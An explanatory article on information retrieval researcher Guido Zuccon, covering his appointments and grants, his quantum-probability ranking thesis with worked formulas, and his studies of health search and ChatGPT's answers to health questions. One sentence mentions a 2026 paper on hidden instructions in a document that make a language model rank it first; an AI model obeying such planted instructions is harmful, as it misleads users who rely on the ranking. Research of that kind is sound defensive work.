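# Guido Zuccon: career and research in information retrieval

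## Posts, fellowships and the partnership with Bevan Koopman

Guido Zuccon is a computer scientist who studies how search engines rank documents, how to measure whether they do it well, and whether people who rely on the results end up better informed. He is a professor at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia, where he leads the Information Engineering Lab, or ielab. Since 2025 he has also been a research scientist at Google Research Australia, according to his University of Queensland staff biography, *Professor Guido Zuccon*. He began with the theory of ranking, turned to searches for health information, and now works largely on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. His most frequent collaborator is Bevan Koopman of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

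### Information retrieval and how researchers test it

Zuccon works in information retrieval, the study of how to search a large collection for the documents or answers a person needs. Web search is the most familiar example, but the same methods help doctors search medical journals and lawyers find precedents. Typically, a person enters a query of a few words, and the system scores the documents that might match and ranks them. But a query describes the person's need poorly. Someone who types "headache fever" may want a cause, a remedy, or reassurance that they don't need to go to hospital, and a page can contain both words without helping with any of these. Researchers therefore consider a document's relevance, meaning whether it helps with the need behind the query, and they usually have human assessors judge this.

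To compare two systems fairly, researchers have to run both on the same test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and assessors' relevance judgements. Some collections contain millions of documents, far more than anyone can read, so assessors usually read only those that several existing systems ranked near the top, and researchers count the rest as not relevant. Many of the best-known collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST in which teams test systems on shared tasks.

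Once the results have been judged for relevance, a system's score can be calculated. A common measure is precision at 10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant. If *r*₁ is 1 when the first result is relevant and 0 when it isn't, and *r*₂ to *r*₁₀ are defined the same way for the other nine, then precision at 10 is (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₀) / 10. A system with four relevant results in its first ten scores 0.4 on that query. A single query is very weak evidence, so researchers average over many. If one system averages 0.42 and another 0.47, the second returns an average of half a relevant result more in its first ten, and a statistical test can indicate whether a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

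Precision at 10 ignores the order of the ten results, so four relevant pages score 0.4 whether they are at the top or the bottom. It treats each document on its own, so ten copies of one good page get a perfect score. It also depends on what the assessors meant by relevant. If they meant on topic, a page that answers a health question wrongly can still count. Zuccon worked on documents that repeat one another in his doctorate, and on pages that are on topic but wrong in his health research. He also studied how far assessors agree, across types of assessor and levels of pay, in a paper that won a best-paper award in 2016 at CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC.

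### From Padua to Brisbane

Zuccon earned a master's degree in computer engineering from the University of Padua in 2007, with the highest honours. He received a PhD from the University of Glasgow in 2012 for a thesis on ranking documents with quantum probability theory. His advisers were Leif Azzopardi and Keith van Rijsbergen, according to the thesis abstract in Research Link Australia's *ORCID Profile*.

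Zuccon moved to Australia before he received his degree. From 2011 to 2014 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian e-Health Research Centre, the part of CSIRO that works on health data and software. He joined Queensland University of Technology as a lecturer in 2014, became a senior lecturer in 2017, and moved to the University of Queensland in 2018. All three employers are in Brisbane, which helps explain how he kept working with the same small group of co-authors through two changes of job.

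Zuccon is a Professorial Research Fellow at the University of Queensland, a research post at the rank of professor. The biography doesn't date his promotion to that rank or any earlier promotion to associate professor. He held the rank by April 2024, when CSIRO called him a professor in its news release *Good evidence confuses ChatGPT when used for health information*.

The research group seems to have moved with him. ielab's *The Information Engineering Lab* describes a group working on search engines, data science and health informatics, based mainly at the University of Queensland, with other members at CSIRO, the University of Strathclyde and the Qatar Computing Research Institute. But its listed former students include some who finished honours degrees at Queensland University of Technology in 2016 and 2017, and the group entered the CLEF evaluations of 2017 and 2018 as "QUT ielab".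 One of those students, Harrisen Scells, was still publishing with Zuccon in 2026. Zuccon is now principal adviser to six doctoral students and associate adviser to three more, and most of their topics involve language models.

### The fellowship and the later grants

Zuccon moved between universities while holding a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a fellowship from the Australian Research Council. The scheme offers up to 200 awards a year, each lasting three years and paying a researcher's salary plus up to A$50,000 a year in project costs (Australian Research Council, 2023). Applicants may have up to five years of research experience since the PhD, with extensions in some cases. Zuccon was near that limit, as his doctorate dated from 2012 and the award was approved in November 2017.

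His project was titled "Searching when the stakes are high: better health decisions from Dr Google". Its premise was that 80 per cent of Australians look up symptoms on Google but many of them, according to evidence cited in the application, find incorrect or unreliable information. Zuccon proposed to find out why and how people fail to find useful health information. He also proposed new ways to evaluate searches where a wrong answer can do harm, and search tools that would help people recognise good information. The official grant record, the Australian Research Council's *Searching when the stakes are high* (2018), has "search engines" in the title instead of the university's "Dr Google" and lists the grant's value as A$346,446.

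The biography dates the fellowship 2018–2020, but the university's grant list dates it 2018–2021. The biography uses the dates of the original award, which the Australian Research Council made to Queensland University of Technology for January 2018 to December 2020. When Zuccon moved to the University of Queensland, the council transferred the grant with him and, in a notice dated 30 October 2018, reset the term to run from 8 October 2018 to 7 October 2021. It later extended the term to the end of 2021. The notice is also the best evidence of when in 2018 he changed employers, because the University of Queensland's term as holder of the grant starts on 8 October.

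The Australian Research Council later funded a second project, from 2021 to 2025, on the queries used in systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on one narrow question. These reviews usually start from a Boolean query, a search expression that joins terms with AND, OR and NOT. A badly built query either misses studies or returns too many irrelevant ones, and the project's aim was to find ways for software to write better queries. From 2020 to 2022, the Grains Research and Development Corporation funded AgAsk, a system that answers grain growers' questions in conversation. Other grants supported work on electronic medical records, on a database of policing research for the Australian Federal Police, and on training search engines without gathering users' data in one place.

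Two grants are still running, both from Australia's Medical Research Future Fund. One, which runs to 2027, funds data infrastructure on the health of First Nations mothers and children. The other, which runs to 2029, funds a national system to test clinical AI in real time. The university's list of grants does not give the amounts or distinguish the projects Zuccon led from those he joined, so it shows the range of his work better than its scale.

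### Which of the current titles are current

The university has updated Zuccon's biography in pieces, and parts of it are out of date. It still describes him in the present tense as an organiser of a TREC task held in 2019. It also calls him information co-director of SIGIR, the special interest group that serves as the field's professional body, but this is no longer correct. SIGIR's *Officers and Volunteers* lists Joel Mackenzie as information director and does not include Zuccon. Mackenzie also works at the University of Queensland and supervises a doctoral student with Zuccon.

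His role running AI research at the Queensland Digital Health Centre is better supported, though his title varies. The centre is a University of Queensland institute that works with hospitals and other partners on the use of digital data in care. The biography calls him its AI director, and CSIRO used much the same title in 2024. The centre's staff list has him as lead of "AI in Healthcare", a team of fourteen other people, and elsewhere on the same page as lead in natural language processing.

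The biography is the only evidence for the honorary readership at Strathclyde (reader is a British rank just below professor). An older version of the University of Queensland page, written when his count of papers was "more than 100" (it is now more than 250), already listed the title, so the line could be a leftover like the SIGIR one. The Google post also rests on the biography, but it was missing from the older version, so somebody added it recently and on purpose, which counts in its favour.

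### Google as funder, employer and object of study

Google funded Zuccon's project "Searching for Better Health" from 2018 to 2022. During almost the same years, the Australian Research Council funded his research into what goes wrong when people consult "Dr Google". Since 2025 he has held a research post at Google while keeping his professorship. He has also evaluated Google's search engine in published research, beginning with a 2015 study with Koopman and João Palotti of how well search engines serve people who try to diagnose themselves.

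The 2015 study came three years before the first Google grant on the university's list, so that money cannot have shaped it. Zuccon's work on commercial search engines was done with Google funding in place from 2018 onwards, and with a Google post from 2025. Nothing in the record suggests that the company influenced a result, and such ties are common in a field where a few firms run the systems that researchers want to study. Still, they are a plain conflict of interest in any new comparison between Google's products and a rival's, and readers of one have reason to look for a disclosure.

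### Bevan Koopman

Koopman took a first degree in information technology at the University of Queensland and by 2003 was publishing there on software for museums and Indigenous communities. Koopman then took a PhD at Queensland University of Technology on searching medical text by meaning. *Bevan Koopman*, a page in the commercial staff directory The Org, gives 2014 as the year Koopman started at CSIRO as a senior research scientist. But Koopman was already writing papers with its Australian e-Health Research Centre by 2011, the year Zuccon arrived there.

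Koopman now leads the Health Search team at that centre and is also an associate professor at the University of Queensland. The Org lists the university posts as past, but the Queensland Digital Health Centre's staff list has Koopman on Zuccon's team as a principal research fellow, and the university is the more reliable source on its own staff. Koopman writes on a personal web page, *Bevan R. Koopman*, that the core of the research has been "helping people find relevant and reliable health information".

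The first joint papers date from late 2012. Webis' *Bevan Koopman*, an author page in an index of information retrieval papers, lists two items by Koopman from 2011, neither with Zuccon, and five from 2012, all with Zuccon. The earliest of the five went to a conference in Hawaii that opened on 29 October 2012. It compared ways of using a body of text to measure how similar two medical concepts are. This matters for search because a doctor may search for "hypertension" when a patient's record contains "high blood pressure", and a system that only matches words will miss the record. The index covers only information retrieval venues, so an earlier joint paper may exist elsewhere, but Zuccon's arrival at CSIRO in 2011 left little time for one.

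By early 2023 the index listed 64 items under Koopman's name, and Zuccon had co-written or co-edited 56 of them. Peter Bruza, Koopman's next most frequent collaborator, had worked on 14. Some of Zuccon and Koopman's joint work produced resources for other researchers: a 2014 program for collecting relevance judgements and a 2016 test collection for matching patients to clinical trials. The two also taught day-long tutorials on health search at information retrieval conferences in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

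CSIRO and the university share people and, to a lesser degree, money, with no sign of a fixed division of labour. Koopman has a post at each. CSIRO has given gifts to support Zuccon's research and topped up PhD students' scholarships. Its e-health centre is a formal partner of the Queensland Digital Health Centre, and AgAsk drew on staff from both institutions and the state's agriculture department. Younger researchers also move between the two. Zhuang recounts in *Shengyao (Arvin) Zhuang 庄胜尧* going from a doctorate at ielab under Zuccon to a postdoctoral post at CSIRO's e-health centre, building medical search systems on language models, and then to a job at Amazon.

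Zuccon has continued to work with Koopman since taking a job at Google. Koopman co-authored seven of the eleven works from 2026 on the University of Queensland's list of Zuccon's publications. Their titles suggest little connection to the pair's 2012 work on patient records. One paper is about training a language model to write Boolean queries for systematic reviews, and another is about how hidden instructions in a document can make a language model rank it first.

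## The Glasgow thesis: ranking documents with quantum probability

Zuccon's doctorate dealt with a weakness in the standard theory of ranking, under which a search engine scores each document independently of the others. One of his supervisors, Keith van Rijsbergen, had proposed in a 2004 book that the mathematics of quantum theory could unify the field's models of search, which were variously based on geometry, probability and logic. Sixteen researchers at six universities, including Zuccon and both his supervisors, outlined a research programme for the idea in *How Quantum Theory is Developing the Field of Information Retrieval* (Song, Lalmas and colleagues, 2010). In *Document Ranking with Quantum Probabilities*, Zuccon (2012) conceded that earlier quantum-inspired models, including his own, had given no strong evidence of better search, and he set out to provide some.

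### The probability ranking principle

The standard theory is the probability ranking principle: estimate the probability that each document is relevant to the query, then list the documents from the highest probability to the lowest. Stephen Robertson gave the usual statement of it in 1977, though he credited earlier authors with the idea. It sounds too obvious to need a proof, but it has one. Suppose that a relevant document costs the user *c* in time and effort, and an irrelevant one costs a larger amount, *k*. If *P* is the probability that a document is relevant, the expected cost of showing it is

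*c*·*P* + *k*·(1 − *P*) = *k* − (*k* − *c*)·*P*

Since *k* is larger than *c*, this cost falls as *P* rises, so showing the document with the highest *P* next always gives the lowest cost.

The proof holds only if a document's probability of relevance, *P*, does not depend on what the user has already read. Near-duplicates break this assumption. Suppose two news sites carry the same agency story, and each copy has a probability of 0.6. The principle puts them first and second. If the first copy answers the user's question, the second adds nothing, and if the first copy fails, the second fails for the same reason.

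One page can also make another more useful, as when each gives half of an answer and neither is useful alone. Experiments in the 1980s had already found that people score the same documents differently when they see them in a different order. *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) adds that the principle assumes people read down the list in order, when in fact they skip.

Ambiguous queries make the problem worse. Zuccon gives the example of "virus", which could mean an infection, a malicious program or a film. If most people who type it mean the infection, pages about infections will have the highest probabilities and can fill the first screen, leaving no results there for people who meant something else.

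### From two slits to a ranking rule

Zuccon built the alternative on an analogy with the double-slit experiment in physics. A source fires particles, such as electrons, at a screen with two slits, and a second screen behind it records where they land. With only slit A open, a particle lands at a given spot on the second screen with probability *p*(A), and with only slit B open, with probability *p*(B). On Zuccon's account, ordinary probability predicts *p*(A) + *p*(B) when both are open, since each particle goes through one slit or the other. The measured value is higher than this sum at some spots and lower at others.

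Quantum theory gets the right value by giving each route an amplitude, which is a complex number with a size and an angle. The size is the square root of the probability. Physicists add the two amplitudes first and square the size of the result afterwards, which gives

*p*(A and B open) = *p*(A) + *p*(B) + 2·√*p*(A)·√*p*(B)·cos θ

where θ is the difference between the two angles. The last term is the interference. Because cos θ can be anything from −1 to 1, interference can raise the total or lower it.

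In the analogy the particle is the user, each slit is a document, and opening a slit means showing that document. A particle hitting the chosen spot stands for a user who is satisfied and stops searching. Now suppose document A is already at the top of the list and the system must choose the next one. *P*(A) is the same whichever candidate it picks, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the candidate's own probability plus its interference with A. For the third place, the system adds the candidate's interference with each of the two documents already listed, and so on down the list. The score of a candidate *d* is

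*P*(*d*) + the sum, over every document *d*′ already ranked, of 2·√*P*(*d*)·√*P*(*d*′)·cos θ

The first document has nothing to interfere with, so it is the same one that ranks first under the classical principle. This rule is the quantum probability ranking principle, which Zuccon and both supervisors had first published in a 2009 paper, *The quantum probability ranking principle for information retrieval*.

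A search engine has no angles to measure, so cos θ must be estimated another way. Van Rijsbergen had suggested storing a word's rarity as the angle of a complex number. Zuccon tried this on five collections and got worse results on all of them. For the ranking rule, he replaced cos θ with the negative of the similarity between the two documents, usually measured by how closely their word weights correlate. Two documents that use the same words with the same emphasis have a similarity near 1, and so the strongest negative interference.

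Zuccon borrowed only a formula from quantum theory, and an ordinary computer can calculate it with square roots and multiplication. He says he does not assume that quantum phenomena occur in search.

Take three documents. A has probability 0.6. B has 0.55 and a similarity of 0.9 to A, so it is close to a duplicate. C has only 0.4, but its similarity to A is 0.1. The classical order is A, B, C. Under the new rule A still comes first, and the other two then score

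B: 0.55 − 2 × √0.55 × √0.6 × 0.9 ≈ −0.48

C: 0.40 − 2 × √0.40 × √0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.30

so C takes second place.

The penalty is severe enough that B would fall behind C at any similarity to A above about 0.22, which is far short of duplication. A page with a 1 per cent chance of being relevant and no similarity to A would also rank well ahead of B, with a score of 0.01.

The scores also don't work as probabilities, so the formula makes sense only as a way of ranking documents. As probabilities, they would mean that A and B together satisfy the user with probability 0.12, although A alone does so with probability 0.6. The ordinary sum fails too, because it is 1.15 and a probability can't exceed 1.

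Zuccon also proves that the quantum rule is optimal, using the same cost argument that supports the classical one. But the proof assumes that quantum probability describes users' behaviour best, which is the point in dispute. He acknowledges that the proof also doesn't cover replacing cos θ with similarity.

### What the experiments found

The first experiments used ordinary retrieval, in which the aim is to find as many relevant documents as possible and assessors judge each one separately. Zuccon took the top 100 documents from a standard word-matching formula and reordered them by each rule. He did this on six TREC collections, ranging from about 130,000 news articles to 1.7 million web pages. The main measure was mean average precision, which is the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears, averaged for each query and then over all queries.

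The quantum rule's mean average precision was 25 to 40 per cent lower than the classical principle's, depending on the collection. On the collection with the largest loss, precision at 10 fell from 0.438 to 0.260, or nearly two fewer relevant documents in the first ten. The worked example gives reason to expect this. Assessors who judge each document separately count a near-duplicate in full, yet the rule can rank it below pages that are almost certainly useless. Zuccon also ran the rule with the sign reversed, so that similarity to earlier documents raised a document's score. That version came within 5 per cent of the classical principle on five of the six collections, and on two it was ahead by less than 1 per cent.

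The second set tested diversity, or how well the top results cover the different aspects of a topic. One collection had about 210,000 *Financial Times* articles and 20 topics, and the other, ClueWeb, had 50 million web pages and 50 topics. Zuccon compared the quantum rule with the classical principle and three other methods. Maximal marginal relevance, from 1998, subtracts from a document's score its similarity to the most similar document already listed. Portfolio theory is adapted from finance, where investors lower risk by buying shares that don't rise and fall together. The interactive probability ranking principle came from Norbert Fuhr, one of the thesis's two examiners. Zuccon's version of it multiplies relevance by dissimilarity.

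The table gives two of the measures. Aspect recall is the share of a topic's aspects that the first ten results cover, while α-nDCG gives more credit to results near the top and less to those that repeat aspects of earlier ones.

| Ranking rule | *Financial Times*: aspect recall | *Financial Times*: α-nDCG | ClueWeb: aspect recall | ClueWeb: α-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical principle | 0.387 | 0.426 | 0.249 | 0.137 |
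| Quantum principle | 0.397 | 0.433 | 0.241 | 0.144 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 0.373 | 0.409 | 0.223 | 0.106 |
| Portfolio theory | 0.387 | 0.426 | 0.268 | 0.151 |
| Interactive principle | 0.419 | 0.461 | 0.224 | 0.132 |

The quantum rule beat the classical one in three of these four comparisons, by small margins. None of its gains on ClueWeb was statistically significant, and Zuccon ran no significance test on the other collection because 20 topics were too few. Fuhr's principle did best on the newspaper articles and portfolio theory on the web pages. In the abstract Zuccon claims that the quantum rule improves on the classical principle and all three rivals, which is more than these figures support. In the conclusion he more modestly calls the gains comparable to those of earlier methods.

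The quantum rule got its best result in a separate experiment. Zuccon tried eight measures of similarity, each in two versions, and one of the sixteen combinations scored 0.115 on ClueWeb, significantly higher than the classical principle (0.093) and portfolio theory (0.105). But this was the best of sixteen attempts on the same queries, and the same similarity measure in its other version scored 0.092, no better than the classical principle. The correlation measure that Zuccon used in the main comparison scored 0.094. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the settings differed.

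He also tested how well each method could do with the best settings for each query, chosen with knowledge of the right answers. Over 98 web queries, the quantum rule scored 0.172 on α-nDCG, against 0.137 for the classical principle. Maximal marginal relevance scored 0.205, though the differences among the four alternatives to the classical principle were not significant. For 65 of the 98 queries, the best setting for the quantum rule gave the classical ranking. So a system would gain a good deal from knowing when to diversify, which the quantum formula can't determine.

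### Is interference only a penalty for redundancy?

A sceptic could say that the physics is decoration. Once cos θ becomes negative similarity, the rule marks a document down for resembling what the user has already seen, and maximal marginal relevance had done that since 1998. Zuccon supplies the means to check this by writing all the methods with the same estimates of relevance and similarity. For a candidate *d*, leaving out a term that is the same for every candidate, the scores are

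- **Maximal marginal relevance:** λ·*P*(*d*) − (1 − λ)·(highest similarity to any listed document)
- **Portfolio theory:** *P*(*d*) − the sum over listed documents *d*′ of 2·*b*·σ²·*w*(*d*′)·similarity
- **Quantum principle:** *P*(*d*) − the sum over listed documents *d*′ of 2·√*P*(*d*)·√*P*(*d*′)·similarity

Here λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty, *b* is the user's attitude to risk, σ² is the uncertainty in the relevance estimates, and *w* is a weight that depends on rank.

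The last two formulas have the same form but weight the penalty differently. They give the same score whenever *b*·σ²·*w*(*d*′) equals √*P*(*d*)·√*P*(*d*′), and Zuccon proposed using a relation of this kind to choose portfolio theory's settings without training data. The two sides must be equal for each pair of documents, so no single fixed setting reproduces the quantum ranking.

Interference can in principle also raise a document's score. If two documents have equal probabilities and a correlation of −1, the second document's score triples. But its score can also rise under maximal marginal relevance and portfolio theory, and Zuccon notes that such correlations are unlikely in practice.

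As Zuccon implemented it, interference is a redundancy penalty with an unusual weighting. The penalty shrinks with the candidate document's own probability of relevance, so similarity matters little for documents that are unlikely to be relevant. When Zuccon reordered longer lists, maximal marginal relevance tended to pull in off-topic pages because they were different, and the quantum rule seemed to suffer least from this. The quantum rule also has no settings to tune once the similarity measure is chosen, whereas portfolio theory requires a search over two. These practical advantages come from the formula, which anyone could have written down without referring to quantum physics.

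In a 2012 paper that won a best-paper award at the European Conference on Information Retrieval, Zuccon, Azzopardi and two co-authors showed that these ranking methods, including the quantum one, can all be described without physics. Each can be treated as the operations research problem of placing facilities as far from one another as possible.

### After the thesis

Later critics questioned the formula itself. In physics, the exact form of interference follows from the geometry of the space of quantum states. *Commentary on Quantum-Inspired Information Retrieval* (2018) accepts that pieces of information can conflict or combine in ways that simple addition misses, but considers it "extremely unlikely" that this particular form can easily be justified in retrieval.

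Supporters could point to a 2010 user study in which people's judgements of a document's relevance to one topic shifted when they saw a second topic alongside it. *Exploiting "Quantum-like Interference" in Decision Fusion for Ranking Multimodal Documents* (2018) cites the study as verifying interference in relevance judgements. The study is good evidence that judgements depend on context, but it doesn't show that the similarity of two documents' wording gives the size of the effect, which Zuccon's rule requires. The 2018 paper used interference differently, to combine evidence from different parts of a document, such as its text and images.

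Uprety, Gkoumas and Song (2020) surveyed the field sixteen years after van Rijsbergen's book and still described it as a growing area with promising results. By then, Zuccon had long since moved on to other problems. He worked on many of them with Koopman, whom he had met on a research visit to Queensland University of Technology during his doctorate.

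## Whether search engines and chatbots give correct health advice

One of those problems was consumer health search, in which people without medical training look for health information. For example, someone with a fish bone stuck in the throat might ask whether drinking vinegar will dissolve it. A page that recommends vinegar may be on topic and easy to understand, but it is worse than an irrelevant page because vinegar doesn't work and can be dangerous to swallow. In his early health studies, Zuccon judged search results mainly by whether they were on topic. He then worked on how easy pages are to understand and, from 2019, increasingly on whether their advice is correct.

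### What Google and Bing returned for symptoms

Zuccon, Koopman and Palotti (2015), in *Diagnose This If You Can*, tested how well search engines serve people who can describe a symptom but don't know its name. Such a person might type "white part of the eye turned green" for jaundice. The researchers took 26 crowdsourced lay descriptions of eight symptoms from an earlier study by Isabelle Stanton and colleagues. They entered each description into Google and Bing from Australia on the same day and kept the first ten results from each search engine, 520 in all.

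Eight postgraduate students and researchers judged the results. None was a medical expert, which was deliberate, because the people who make these searches aren't experts either. One assessor judged all the pages for a given symptom, deciding whether each would help a searcher identify it. The assessors rated 153 results highly relevant, 87 somewhat relevant, 54 on topic but unreliable, and 226 not relevant. The unreliable pages often sold something, such as shampoo for hair loss, and counted as failures.

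On average, 3.1 of Google's first ten results and 2.8 of Bing's were highly relevant. Including somewhat relevant results raised the averages to 4.9 and 4.3. The top result was highly relevant for eight of the 26 queries on Google and six on Bing. Some results were irrelevant. A search for "yellow eyes" returned an Amazon page selling a book of that name, and "baldness in multiple spots" returned a page about cats.

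The paper acknowledges three limits: it used few queries, it treated each query as a whole search although people usually try several, and it did not fully account for how reliable or understandable the pages were. Another problem is that each query had only one right answer. "Dry cracked lips" stood for angular cheilitis, an inflammation at the corners of the mouth, so a page about ordinary chapped lips would count as a miss even though many people who type those words need that page. The study is decent evidence that search engines handled vague descriptions poorly in 2015. It can't show how many people reached a wrong diagnosis, because nobody in it was looking for a diagnosis.

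In an undated QUT news release about the 2015 study, Zuccon, who was then at the university, made two claims that the study had not tested. He warned of "cyberchondria", in which repeated searching makes a person more worried. Someone with a bad head cold, he said, could end up suspecting a brain problem, partly because pages about brain cancer are more popular than pages about flu. He also said that search engines work well once people know the name of their illness. The study did not follow anyone through a series of searches or measure worry, and it did not compare searches using lay descriptions with searches using the illness's name. The evidence for cyberchondria came from earlier work by Ryen White and Eric Horvitz, which the paper cites.

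### From readable pages to correct decisions

Health pages are often too hard to understand for the people who need them. In *Consumer Health Search on the Web*, Palotti, Zuccon and Hanbury (2019) looked for ways to estimate a page's difficulty automatically and rank easier pages higher. Traditional readability formulas count surface features such as long words. On one collection of health pages, the best formula's scores correlated with people's ratings of difficulty at 0.44, and a machine-learning method reached 0.60.

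To evaluate the new rankings, they used a measure that Zuccon had proposed earlier:

score = (1 − *p*) × the sum, over ranks *k*, of *p*^(*k*−1) × *r*(*k*) × *u*(*k*)

Here *r*(*k*) is the relevance of the result at rank *k*, and *u*(*k*) is how understandable it is. The constant *p*, which Palotti and colleagues set at 0.8, gives less weight to results further down. Because the formula multiplies relevance by understandability, a relevant page that nobody can follow adds nothing to the score. But the formula has no term for correctness, so a clearly written page in favour of vinegar for fish bones could get the highest score. The team left reliability to future work and suggested extending the framework to cover it.

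Two years later, Zuccon and Koopman helped test whether people reach the right conclusion. In *Search Engines vs. Symptom Checkers*, Cross, Mourad and colleagues (2021) gave 64 people eight short cases, such as an 18-year-old with a severe headache, fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light (meningitis). Each person worked on four cases with a search engine built on Bing and the other four with a copy of the symptom checker run by Healthdirect, an Australian government service. The symptom checker asks a series of questions and advises how urgently to seek care. Participants gave a diagnosis and a level of urgency before and after using each system.

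Participants changed about 60 per cent of their diagnoses. Few of their final diagnoses were correct, yet their confidence generally rose. The search engine led to more correct diagnoses than the Healthdirect checker in seven of the eight cases and tied in the other. However, the comparison favoured the search engine, because the checker doesn't name a diagnosis and users had to infer one. The researchers found no significant difference between the systems on urgency, which matters more for safety. Most participants were under 35, and all were reading about invented patients, so people who are older or actually ill may behave differently.

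TREC's health misinformation track, which began in 2019 as the Decision Track, dealt directly with correctness. TREC's discussion group for the track lists Zuccon as a co-organiser with Charles Clarke, Christina Lioma and Mark Smucker. He also co-wrote the *Overview of the TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track* with four others (Clarke, Rizvi and colleagues, 2020). By 2021 he was no longer among the coordinators listed in NIST's *Overview*, though he and Koopman later used that year's questions to test ChatGPT.

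Each question in the 2021 track concerns a treatment, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?", and the organisers took the right answer from a credible medical source. Assessors recorded whether a page was useful, whether it supported the treatment or advised against it, and how credible it was (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021, *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*). Ice is not recommended for burns, so a page that supports using it is wrong. The organisers preferred useless pages to wrong ones, and ranked a wrong page from an excellent source as the most harmful.

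Each system received one score for how closely its ranking matched an ideal list of helpful pages and another for how closely it matched a list of harmful ones. A standard word-matching method scored 0.122 for help and 0.144 for harm. The best systems scored about 0.298 for help and 0.040 for harm, but only after people had reworded the questions to reflect the right answers, and an ordinary search engine wouldn't have those answers.

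### ChatGPT with and without a web page

Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Koopman and Zuccon gave it 100 of the track's questions, 50 each from 2021 and 2022 (*Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear*, 2023). They asked it to answer yes or no and explain why. They then reworded each question as a negative, so that "Can X treat Y?" became "X can't treat Y?", and reversed the correct answer to match.

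In another experiment, they added the text of one web page to the question and told ChatGPT to consider both the page and its existing knowledge. This imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds documents and a language model uses them in its answer. The experiment used only the 35 questions from 2021 that had the necessary page judgements. The researchers ran everything ten times and averaged the results. They also repeated each set-up with "unsure" allowed as an answer, and counted it as wrong.

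| What ChatGPT received | Questions | Correct, yes or no only | Correct, "unsure" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100 | 80% | 33% |
| Question reworded as a negative | 100 | 56% | 4% |
| Question with one web page | 35 | 63% | 28% |

The right-hand column looks alarming mainly because of the scoring. Every question had a yes or no answer, so "unsure" always counted as wrong, even when it was sensible. Koopman and Zuccon were strict because a hopeful reader could take an unsure answer as encouragement. Asked about vinegar and the fish bone, for example, ChatGPT said it was unsure but added that vinegar might help. They also found that when the right answer was yes, ChatGPT usually said so and never said no, but it was unsure about most of the treatments that don't work.

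The fall from 80 to 56 per cent suggests that ChatGPT was sensitive to wording, but some of the fall may come from the ambiguity of "no" in English. If someone asks, "Vinegar can't dissolve a fish bone?", "No" can mean "No, it can't", which is correct. The researchers recorded most answers automatically from the first word, so they would have marked that reply wrong.

### Does correct evidence make the answers worse?

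The web-page experiment doesn't establish Koopman and Zuccon's stronger conclusion that adding evidence lowers accuracy even when the evidence is correct.

The 80 and 63 per cent figures come from different sets of questions, and the 2021 questions seem to be harder. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, gave several models the track's questions without any web page. With the wording that worked best overall, GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, got 88 per cent of the 2022 questions right but only 68 per cent of those from 2021. If the ChatGPT that Koopman and Zuccon tested had a similar gap, it would have scored about 70 per cent on the 2021 questions without a page, and the choice of questions would account for more than half of the fall to 63.

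Koopman and Zuccon used the track's labels, under which a "supporting" page is one in favour of the treatment. If the treatment doesn't work, that page is misinformation, and half of the full set of 50 questions from 2021 concern such treatments. They found that ChatGPT went from a right answer to a wrong one slightly more often after a supporting page than after a contrary one, and took this to mean that even good evidence does harm. To test that claim, they would have had to group the pages by whether they agreed with the right answer.

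Comparing ChatGPT's answers to the same question avoids the problem of different question sets. When ChatGPT switched between yes and no after seeing a page, its new answer was wrong 68 per cent of the time. Since only two answers were possible, its earlier answer had been right in each of those cases. So for every 100 switches, it lost 68 right answers and gained 32, a net loss of 36.

This is good evidence that the pages did harm on balance, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT was especially likely to follow bad ones. If 70 to 80 per cent of its first answers were correct and the pages made it switch at random, 70 to 80 per cent of the switches would be from right to wrong, which is at least as bad as what happened.

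The study therefore supports the narrower finding that a single web page could overturn ChatGPT's correct answers, and that ChatGPT was poor at distinguishing pages that should change its answer from pages that should not. An earlier draft from February 2023, *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (Zuccon and Koopman, 2023), came closer to this, stating that incorrect evidence can mislead the model into a wrong answer. Zuccon and Koopman added the claim about correct evidence in the version they presented at a language-processing conference that December.

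CSIRO's news release of 4 April 2024 was less careful still. It opened with the claim that ChatGPT becomes less reliable as it receives more evidence, with accuracy falling as low as 28 per cent. But the researchers never varied the amount of evidence, since each prompt contained one page. The 28 per cent should be compared with the 33 per cent that ChatGPT scored without a page when it could also answer "unsure". Koopman suggested in the release that evidence might add "too much noise", but said the team didn't know the cause. Zuccon said that major search engines were already combining language models with search, and that the interaction between the two was "still poorly understood". His statement is easier to defend than the release's opening claim, because it doesn't depend on whether the evidence was correct.

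### What later tests found

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also ran the comparison that the 2023 study lacked. They gave language models three passages from Google's top results and sorted the cases by how many contained the right answer. Accuracy rose with the number of correct passages. The models hardly ever failed when all three were correct, and accuracy dropped sharply when none was, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions. This is strong evidence against the idea that giving models correct information makes their answers worse.

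Whether search helped overall depended on the questions and the model. On the 2020 questions, which were all about COVID-19, four of the five models did worse with a single Google passage than without one. On the other two sets, the models tended to improve, and an older and weaker model went from 36 per cent to above 70 per cent on the 2021 questions. Most of the differences were not statistically significant because each set had only 50 questions.

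The same researchers compared the models with search engines alone. Between 50 and 70 per cent of search results gave the correct answer, against about 80 per cent of the models' replies. Most of the shortfall came from pages that didn't answer the question. Of the pages that did, 80 to 90 per cent were right. But the researchers used a language model to read the pages, and a person might have read some of them differently.

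A trial with real users found a smaller gap. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* (Simmich, 2025), 97 adults in Queensland used either Google or Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, to answer questions about health services and subsidies. Copilot users averaged 68.2 per cent and Google users 65.9. Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. The trial offers little evidence about medical advice, because finding an aged-care service is a different problem from judging a treatment, but it is a reminder that a tool's accuracy can differ from that of its users.

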